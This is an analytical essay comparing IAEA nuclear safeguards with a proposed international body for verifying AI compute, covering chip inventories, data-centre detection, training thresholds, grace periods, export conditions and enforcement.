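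The largest sites are also hard to hide. The record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Small or mobile systems are less promising to inspect. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices such as weapons.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

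A compute declaration could cover chips, data centres or training runs.

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models use. A state could list each chip's type, serial number, owner and location. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert chip counts into "H100-equivalents", where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

A data centre is a building with the power, cooling and network links that let many chips work together. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW).

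A training run is one use of the chips, with a beginning and an end. Its size is:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 20,000 H100s two years.

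The chip inventory has to come first, because the AI body could not check a declared training run without knowing which chips were available for it. But a state could declare every chip and building honestly and still conceal what it trained.

The body would also need a threshold, like the IAEA's significant quantity, but nobody knows how large a model must be to become dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets the lowest limit and would also require states to register any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, a much wider gap than the factor of two among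 experts who dispute the IAEA's figure for plutonium.

### From uranium accounts to chip accounts

Most of the main safeguards tools have a plausible counterpart for AI.

| Nuclear safeguards | Counterpart for AI | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report on nuclear material | Inventory of AI chips | Count the chips and compare sales and factory records |
| Design information on a plant | Description of a data centre's power, cooling, racks and network | Visit the site and compare satellite images |
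| Routine inspection of material and records | Chip counts and checks on workloads, the jobs the chips run | Examine logs, measure power and rerun some of the declared jobs |
| Undeclared plant | Hidden data centre | Trace missing chips, study electricity data and interview staff |

In one way, chips are easier to account for than plutonium. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so a careful count has no measurement error, whereas a reprocessing plant can never weigh its plutonium exactly.

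The uncertainty returns when inspectors ask what the chips did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden training run:

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours verified

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If inspectors can verify 95 per cent of them, about 1.1 million remain unexplained. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that is enough for 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the strictest proposed limit but far below the loosest. A site ten times as large would have ten times as much unexplained computing, much as measurement errors grow with throughput at a nuclear plant.

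#### Krawec's comparison of IAEA tools

In the most detailed comparison, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for a counterpart to each in model development and in compute. The tools draw on three streams of information: what states report, what inspectors collect, and other sources such as news and trade data. Krawec also assessed how technically complex each counterpart would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could start.

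| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | Krawec's overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of news, company announcements, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish more about compute use, audits and incidents | Medium |
| Physical inventory listing | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

Krawec considers hardware lists conceptually sound but rates them low because no organisation has the power to demand them. This obstacle is more political than technical, so if states founded an AI body with that power, the main objection to compute declarations would disappear. The top-rated database needs no state's consent, so researchers could build it now, but it would contain only what others had already made public.

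### Which checks are ready

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness, from usable now to speculative. The table uses those ratings, except for satellites, whose rating is based on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Declared chips are present | Usable now | Takes many staff and is not continuous |
| Satellite images | A large site exists | Usable now | Unreliable below about 10 MW |
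| Electricity data | A site draws power like a data centre | Usable now as a rough guide | Other heavy computing can look similar |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Near-term | Older chips may be missing |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | Many existing chips lack the necessary firmware |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip performed | Needs research | No working prototypes |
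| Proof of training | How a developer trained a declared model | Needs research | No secure, efficient method yet |

The simplest inspection methods are the closest to ready. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with access could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to detect chips being removed. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist.

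Location checks would reduce the need for visits. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 km. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and lets another device answer for it. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that the method cannot be added to chips that lack suitable firmware, so those chips will escape location checks for as long as they remain useful.

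Meters inside chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If work began now, the meters would be widely deployed by about 2032 to 2034.

Researchers have made more progress in identifying workloads from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, made 930 five-second recordings of the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their software distinguished training from ordinary use of a model and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways. For three of the disguises, an improved detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training, even though the disguise was new to it. However, the probe has to be beside the chip, and a large site has tens of thousands of chips. *Detecting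 AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the harder task of detecting training from a whole facility's power meter. Training repeats the same steps, which gives the power draw a regular rhythm that ordinary use lacks.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends several independent checks, so that a state would have to defeat them all to cheat. It describes six: security features in chips, devices that monitor the network between chips, sensors for power and other physical signals, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last three rely on people and need little preparation. Until researchers solve a long list of problems, a determined state could probably get round the three technical ones. An AI body would therefore depend heavily on inspectors and informants in its first years.

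### Horinger from above

Outsiders can learn a lot about some data centres without any declaration. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, mainly from satellite images.

They identified four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they calculated how much heat each building could shed and so how much computing equipment it could power. The total was 286 MW. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured blurs around fans suggested that three of the buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of the equipment in those three at 170 MW, assuming that about 76 per cent of the racks are occupied, based on a reported figure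 for the area.

The images could not show which chips were inside, so the analysts inferred this from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that chips enter service four months after sale. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

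The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. That range of 105,000 is about five times the number of chips in Parshall's two-year run of 10²⁷ operations. The estimate is good enough to compare national industries, but a state could hide a very large training project within the margin of error. An inspector with access could count the chips directly.

Horinger was also an easy case, because Huawei's documents and local government announcements had described it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds satellite images better for following construction than for discovering data centres. In April 2025, a company announced that the steel structures of a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates were complete, but a satellite image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations.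 An AI body could use satellite images in the same way to check the building plans that states declare.

### Finding what a state leaves out

Smaller hidden sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents usually has conspicuous cooling towers, while one with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. One computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

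Another approach is to look for missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. The AI body would then have a problem like the IAEA's in South Africa, where inspectors had to reconstruct past production before they could trust the country's initial report.

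Electricity records helped in South Africa, and Parshall argues that they could reveal even tiny data centres. A site with 16 H100s and its cooling draws about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes. Many businesses use that much, but few use it steadily day and night. In a sample of buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only 0.8 per cent used power that steadily. In a precedent from British Columbia, a power company cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by more than 80 per cent, partly by comparing the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers paid for.

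The method is much weaker if the chips share a meter with a large factory or office, because inspectors would then have to visit many possible hosts. Parshall finds that, in many scenarios, the number of visits in the United States would be similar to the roughly 30,000 workplace-safety inspections conducted there each year. That is about ten times the number of field verifications the IAEA carried out worldwide in 2025. National regulators would probably have to do most of this work.

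Parshall's main concern is private developers who hide from their own government. If the government itself ran a secret site, it could also falsify the electricity data. The AI body would then need its own instruments on the grid or evidence from another source.

### Where the nuclear analogy weakens

A chip that has trained a dangerous model looks the same as one that has forecast the weather. In Iran, by contrast, inspectors found uranium particles at sites where nuclear work had ended well over a decade earlier. Inspectors checking AI chips must therefore collect evidence while the work is happening or secure reliable logs.

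The MIRI draft therefore requires continuous on-site verification at declared sites. If inspectors cannot be confident about what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. This would work technically, but it would give the AI body a power over working plants that the IAEA has never had. Scher and Thiergart describe a milder option: restricting the data that can pass between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run.

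A second difficulty is that copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance, whereas stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short. Inspectors could require the data centre to be guarded closely enough that the weights cannot leave, or they could rely on the chip inventory, since running thousands of copies still takes chips. Neither helps much once a developer has published the weights, and fine-tuning a copy typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used for its initial training.

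Private companies own most of the facilities that an AI body would inspect. In 1970, West Germany and Japan also feared that nuclear inspections would expose their companies' secrets. A nuclear inspector might learn a trade secret, but an AI inspector with too much access could steal the whole model. Baker and colleagues therefore favour methods that check the work without revealing the model. One is to rerun parts of a training job on a small cluster that both sides trust, though Scher and Thiergart call building such a cluster "a tall order".

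The most serious difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then:

operations needed after *t* years = operations needed today ÷ *g*ᵗ

Parshall estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability currently falls by a factor of about 3 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take about 10²⁵ in two years. At a factor of 1.5, which Parshall uses for a world under a strict treaty, the same drop would take nearly six years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen in a comparable way, so the IAEA has not had to keep lowering its threshold.

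An AI body could lower its threshold regularly, but it would then have to find smaller and smaller sites. Developers can also spread training across several small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections.

Koopmanschap and Barten offer a partial answer. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, the size of the site matters much less, and they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. This makes the opening inventory even more important than the initial report is under the NPT, and each year without a registry adds chips that inspectors would later have to find. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore urges governments to identify stockpiles now and to encourage small buyers to rent computing over the internet instead of owning chips.

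The plan also depends on chip production staying concentrated and on access to the factories in every producing country. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by March 2026, so a registry that excluded China's chip industry would have a large gap.

### What access would secure

Miles Brundage, a co-author of the study by Baker and colleagues, supports an "IAEA for AI" but expects less from it than many advocates do. His *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* describes a body that would know where the biggest data centres are, check that chips and weights are not leaving them, and audit AI systems against agreed standards. Rival governments could then be confident that everyone was taking basic precautions. To be believed, the body would need expert, international staff whom all sides regarded as neutral.

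Brundage thinks computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there is one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. The comparison is loose, since the nine are countries that have nuclear weapons, not suppliers of the technology. The narrow chip supply chain is still an advantage for monitoring.

Access would be most useful at the largest sites. Brundage considers it feasible to track the ten biggest data centres and the ten most capable models, but much harder to track the top 100 or 1,000. Even at a site they knew well, inspectors might miss some facts, such as whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

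Inspectors might also have very little time. The 2015 nuclear deal was designed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which left time to negotiate. Brundage warns that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or minutes, though nobody yet knows. Monthly visits would be useless against such changes, and he suggests that trusted AI systems might have to do some of the auditing.

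Even perfect information would not settle a dispute. Brundage points out that Iran was bombed although hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about it. If an AI body established that a state had broken the rules, other governments would still have to agree on how to respond.

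## Applying the nuclear entry terms to an AI body

As of early December 2026, none of the main international arrangements on AI includes inspection. The founders of an AI body could therefore still set its entry terms before anyone joined, as the NPT's drafters could in 1968.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, is the nearest thing to a global AI organisation. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also names Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon, and describes the organisation as outside the United Nations system. WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and keep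 AI beneficial, safe and fair. Neither account mentions a duty to declare computing capacity or admit inspectors.

China and the United States have separately begun to talk about accidents. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November their presidents also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but each government learns through it only what the other chooses to say.

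The United States is also organising its partners. In November 2026, nine governments signed a declaration on protecting AI technology and its supply chain. 박 (2026), in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, lists them as the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Israel, the United Kingdom, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and reports that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden are expected to follow. The signatories plan working groups but have announced no common conditions for buyers.

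### Monitoring before benefits

The case for putting monitoring first runs as follows:

1. A member that nobody monitors enjoys the benefits of membership, while the other members bear the risk that it is breaking the rules.
2. The NPT shows that governments can leave a duty unfulfilled for decades if lateness costs them nothing.
3. An AI body should therefore grant the benefits only once a state's declaration and monitoring are working.

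The claim about risk is strong for a state with many chips. Access to advanced chips is probably the most valuable thing an AI body could offer, but a state would also need those chips to break the rules. A state that imports 100,000 chips and then delays its declaration already has the hardware to do so. The claim is weak for a state with almost no chips, because its unmonitored membership would endanger nobody.

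The nuclear record supports the second premise, because Somalia took 56 years to bring its agreement into force and 47 states were overdue in 2002. Most of those governments were neglectful rather than hostile, so a benefit that starts only when monitoring starts would give them a reason to act.

The conclusion also assumes, without saying so, that the body controls something its members want and that monitoring is possible within a reasonable time. If monitoring counted as "working" only once every chip had a meter inside it, the benefits would have to wait until the 2030s. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, cautions that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. A safer, more modest standard would count monitoring as working once the state has filed an inventory of its chips, inspectors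 have counted a sample at sites they chose, and they can return to the largest sites.

This is less strict than requiring inspection before entry. A state could join at once and be bound by its promises, while the benefits arrived in stages:

| What the state has done | What begins |
|---|---|
| Ratified the agreement | Its duty to respect the limits on training, and technical help with its inventory |
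| Filed an inventory that inspectors have spot-checked | Its vote, and access to other members' declarations |
| Opened its largest sites to regular monitoring | Export licences for advanced chips, and the right to sell AI products to other members |

The middle stage would prevent members from asking to see others' declarations before completing their own, as the United States and Pakistan did under the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

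Two published proposals differ on whether checking comes before the benefits of membership. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify whole countries. A country would qualify once its laws met agreed standards and its regulator could enforce them. Participating states would refuse imports of products that use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. A country would therefore be checked before it benefited. The scheme does not cover military AI.

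The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives parties 120 days from its entry into force to find their larger chip clusters, move them into declared sites and file a register. Chip sales between parties have a presumption of approval, even if the buyer has not filed yet. The draft's technical body must still approve each transfer, so it could make filing a condition in practice. The draft has no separate article on accession and does not make clear when a state that joined three years later would have to file.

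| | Trager and colleagues | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Start of monitoring | Before certification, and so before market access | Register within 120 days of entry into force |
| Who inspects companies | National regulators, or the organisation if a state asks | The technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |
| Who changes the rules | The organisation revises its standards, and states must keep up to stay certified | The United States and China, for every party |
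| Chip exports | Certification can be a condition | Sales to non-members normally refused |

### Objections to the order

Strict terms would keep some governments out. If the NPT had required working inspections before entry, over a third of its non-nuclear-weapon members might still have been outside it in 1979. Granting the benefits in stages reduces this problem, because even a government that is slow to set up inspections makes its promise when it joins. Some governments would still see little point in joining if the benefits came later.

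An AI body could start small, as Trager and colleagues suggest, but perhaps it could not stay small for long. MIRI estimated in a 2025 draft that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China stopped too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. An eighteen-month grace period for everyone else would use up most of that time.

Withholding benefits does little to a state that already has them, and the United States and China both have leading developers and their own chip designs. Trager and colleagues point out that the nuclear-weapon states shared an interest in stopping others from acquiring nuclear weapons, which made the IAEA easier to govern, whereas powerful states disagree more about regulating AI.

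For these two countries, the main benefit would have to be knowing what the other is doing. That was enough for the United States and the Soviet Union in the INF Treaty, where each side admitted inspectors so that it could send its own. Import rules might add some pressure, because American companies want to sell AI in Europe and Japan. But neither would persuade a government that valued its lead in AI more than information or sales. Entry terms cannot make the two leaders willing to join, though they can help willing leaders bring in other states.

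Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. Trager and colleagues worry that governments would use an international inspectorate to learn their rivals' methods, so they would leave inspections of the most advanced companies to national regulators. This protects secrets but makes the inspections less credible, since China would have to trust an American regulator's word about American companies. They themselves quote Hans Blix, the former IAEA head, who compared inspections to those of a lift company and doubted that people would trust a sign from the building's owner.

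Even choosing a training limit can require secret information. If a company discovered how to train a model with a tenth of the computing power, the AI body would need to know to lower its limit, but the company's government would prefer to keep the discovery secret.

The MIRI draft requires much more disclosure. Before any training run above 10²² operations, the state must show the technical body its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. It would be very hard to persuade companies whose value lies in their methods to accept this. A count of chips reveals far less, so the body could make the count a condition of the first benefits and negotiate access to code separately.

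Defenders of a lenient rule can also point out that by June 2026 only one NPT party still had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, although late states had faced hardly any penalty. Whether the same patience would be good enough for AI depends on what a state could do while the others waited for it to accept inspections.

### How many training runs fit into a grace period

Suppose a state joins with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of that speed. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform:

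100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

| Time without monitoring | Total operations | Complete 90-day runs, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 0 |
| 120 days, as in the MIRI draft | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 18 months, as in the NPT | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 6 |
| 6 years 4 months, North Korea's actual gap between joining and inspection | 8 × 10²⁷ | 25 |

This state could exceed the lowest training limit in the published proposals, 10²⁴ operations, in about seven hours and the highest, 10²⁷, in nine and a half months. An NPT-style grace period would therefore give it enough time to exceed any of these limits.

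The calculation assumes that the state uses all its chips for one run at a time, without interruption. If it achieved only half the assumed speed, it could complete three such runs in the eighteen months. Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The largest data centre, Colossus 2, has nearly twelve times the computing capacity and could finish each run in about eight days. Training methods also improve, and if the computing needed for a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a run at the end of the eighteen months would need only about a fifth of the operations.

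These figures show what a state could do, though most governments would probably not plan to do it. But delay does more lasting damage than it did in the nuclear case, because chips keep no trace of the models they have trained. An inspector who arrived after eighteen months could count all the chips and still not know what they had been used for.

A shorter deadline helps only up to a point. The MIRI draft mentions an alternative timetable in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. In ten days, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 35 times the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. With a limit that low, no practical deadline is safe by itself. The state would also have to pause large training runs until inspectors arrived, or accept a crude check, such as a sealed power meter, from the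 first day.

### A model agreement that can change

An AI body could copy the IAEA's practice of giving every state nearly the same text, but it would need an easier way to amend that text than getting separate consent from more than 180 states. AI rules would go out of date much faster than nuclear ones because training methods keep improving.

The Additional Protocol has a better procedure for its technical annexes, which the IAEA's Board can amend for every state with four months' notice. If the computing power needed for training falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls by about 30 per cent in four months, so a similar delay would be tolerable for an AI limit.

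The MIRI draft is faster still. The head of its technical body can change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's initial members are the United States and China. Together they can also amend the treaty for every party, while other members may only make recommendations. Other governments would have to sign a text that those two countries can rewrite, and Argentina and Brazil stayed out of the NPT for decades over a milder inequality.

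Certification offers a way around the problem. Under the scheme of Trager and colleagues, a state that did not adopt a new standard would lose its certificate and the trade that came with it. No government would be bound without its consent, and old versions of the standard could not remain in force by default. The disadvantage, which Cameroon raised about the Additional Protocol, is that a standard can become compulsory in practice without anyone having agreed to it.

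A fair compromise would put the main duties in the treaty and the numbers in an annex. A large majority of members, including those with the most computing power, could then change the annex for everyone. This would give the leading states a veto, which they would probably demand anyway. The veto may also produce weak rules; Brundage warns that common standards can end up covering only the most egregious risks.

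### A lighter regime for states with few chips

Full monitoring would be wasteful in a country with a few dozen advanced chips in its universities. The IAEA's original small quantities protocol was sensibly meant to avoid similar waste, but it suspended the initial report and the inspections that could have shown whether a state qualified. An AI body should keep both for every member and suspend only the routine checks for members with few chips.

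The limit needs to be set carefully. Trager and colleagues suggest, as examples, that countries might license training runs above 10²⁴ operations and data centres with more than 1,000 chips. At the speeds assumed above, a data centre with exactly 1,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. If the run went on longer, the developer would need a licence, but the data centre would not, so it would have no duty to report the run.

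The MIRI draft derives its limit of 16 H100-equivalents from the training ban. Sixteen H100s, working at half their peak speed in a less precise number format, would need two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations. The draft concedes, however, that clusters below about 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

A limit for each site also gives a state a reason to divide its chips among many sites. A national total would be a better basis for deciding which states get lighter terms. It should include foreign-owned chips, because a small country can host a very large foreign data centre. The AI body could compare the declared total with the sales records of the few companies that make advanced chips. Smuggled and second-hand chips would be harder to trace, so inspectors would still need the right to visit.

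The exemption should expire every year unless the body renews it. If the compute needed to train a given model kept falling by a factor of 3 a year, 1,000 chips could in five years do work that would take about 240,000 today. A permanent exemption like Saudi Arabia's would therefore become more dangerous each year, even if the state never bought another chip.

Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could inspect companies as a service for some small states that would want monitoring but lack the staff for it. The state would keep the power to punish the companies. They cite civil aviation, where an international audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016 led experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train officials there. Similar help would suit the many governments that were late with nuclear safeguards because their officials did not know how to begin.

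### Is the EU a regional inspectorate for AI?

The European Commission is the most obvious candidate. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose AI models (those that can perform many kinds of task), restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission already has experience of nuclear inspection through Euratom.

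The body is fairly independent, as no single member government controls it. Many of the leading developers it oversees are American. Its competence in examining advanced models is harder to judge after only four months.

The Commission's access under the Act is too narrow to check a country's compute declaration. The Act regulates companies and the models they put on the European market, whereas the declaration covers all the large stocks of chips in the country. The Commission could find a dangerous flaw in a chatbot without learning that a member state had an undeclared data centre. Its powers might not cover a developer that trained a model in Europe and kept it for secret government use.

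*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the Act excludes systems marketed exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and finds comparable exclusions in other jurisdictions. Governments often regulate such systems through unpublished rules, so an outsider cannot tell whether a rule exists. Euratom's rules had a similar gap for military material, and the IAEA's agreement closed that gap for the non-nuclear-weapon members.

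For now, the Commission resembles a product-safety regulator more than Euratom. To become a regional inspectorate, it would need accounts of the chips in every member state, access to large data centres regardless of who their customers are, and an agreement that let the AI body make its own checks. Until then, it could share its model evaluations with the AI body, which would spare it some duplicate work, provided the body could repeat a sample of the evaluations.

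### Chips in return for monitoring

Export conditions could give buyers a reason to accept monitoring without requiring a vote in any international council. In one respect they suit chips better than reactors, which run for decades. The MIRI draft puts the useful life of an AI chip at only a few years, so an exporter can regularly check whether the buyer still admits inspectors. Chipmaking machines give the buyer a more lasting capability, so the draft requires consensus in the Executive Council before anyone sells them, even to a member.

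The condition works only if exporters apply it together. Trager and colleagues recommend copying the "no undercut" policy of existing export groups, under which one member does not make a sale that another has refused. The November 2026 declaration might grow into such a group. Its nine signatories include South Korea, which makes much of the fast memory that AI chips need, but not Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips. The Netherlands, home of ASML, was due to sign.

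China's absence is the larger problem. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) describes the agreement as a response to risks involving China, so Beijing has little reason to enforce the agreement's conditions. A country that disliked monitoring could buy from Huawei instead, much as India found other suppliers for its Tarapur power station. Chinese chips are scarcer and less advanced for now, which gives the other exporters some leverage, but that leverage will probably shrink.

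Renting is another way round the condition. The MIRI draft would deny chips to non-members but let them rent computing power in a member's data centre, where inspectors can monitor how they use it. This seems a reasonable concession because it gives outsiders some of the benefits without control of the hardware, and it keeps the supply condition from cutting off hospitals and universities in countries whose governments are slow to join.

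The exporters would also need to avoid the mistake in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 rule, which accepts an interim substitute for the Additional Protocol but sets no end date. An AI rule could allow sales while a buyer prepared for inspections, but only for a fixed period and a limited number of chips. A buyer allowed 1,000 chips for six months could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That exceeds the strictest proposed limit, so under that limit even interim sales would need monitoring.

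### When a monitored member breaks the rules

Good entry terms do not determine what happens after inspectors find a violation. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) values the IAEA's ability to establish facts but argues that enforcement depends on powerful states. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran weakened after the United States left it. The chemical weapons inspectorate suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger action in the Security Council. The inspectorate opened no official investigation after the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

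The MIRI draft would have the same difficulty. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Both countries would gather their own intelligence alongside the official inspections, and the draft permits other measures against a violator, up to military attack. Such measures would be extremely dangerous against a nuclear power.

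Trade conditions partly answer Wasil's criticism, because exporters can stop selling chips without going through the Security Council. Trager and colleagues would go further by requiring states to write the trade restrictions into their own laws as a condition of certification. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues admit that if one major market left, others could follow.

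The collapse of the Iran deal also shows that both sides must keep their promises, including the side offering benefits in return for inspections. A government that is offered chips in return for monitoring will ask how long the supply will last. The body could protect compliant members by requiring exporters to give reasons and notice before they stop supplying a member, though this would also give a member that is cheating more time before it loses its supply.

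Wasil expects compliance to rise and fall with relations between states, and therefore thinks an AI agreement should aim to give safety researchers more time, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years. On that view, a slow start is especially harmful. If the agreement lasted only ten years, an eighteen-month grace period would use up 15 per cent of it before monitoring had to begin.
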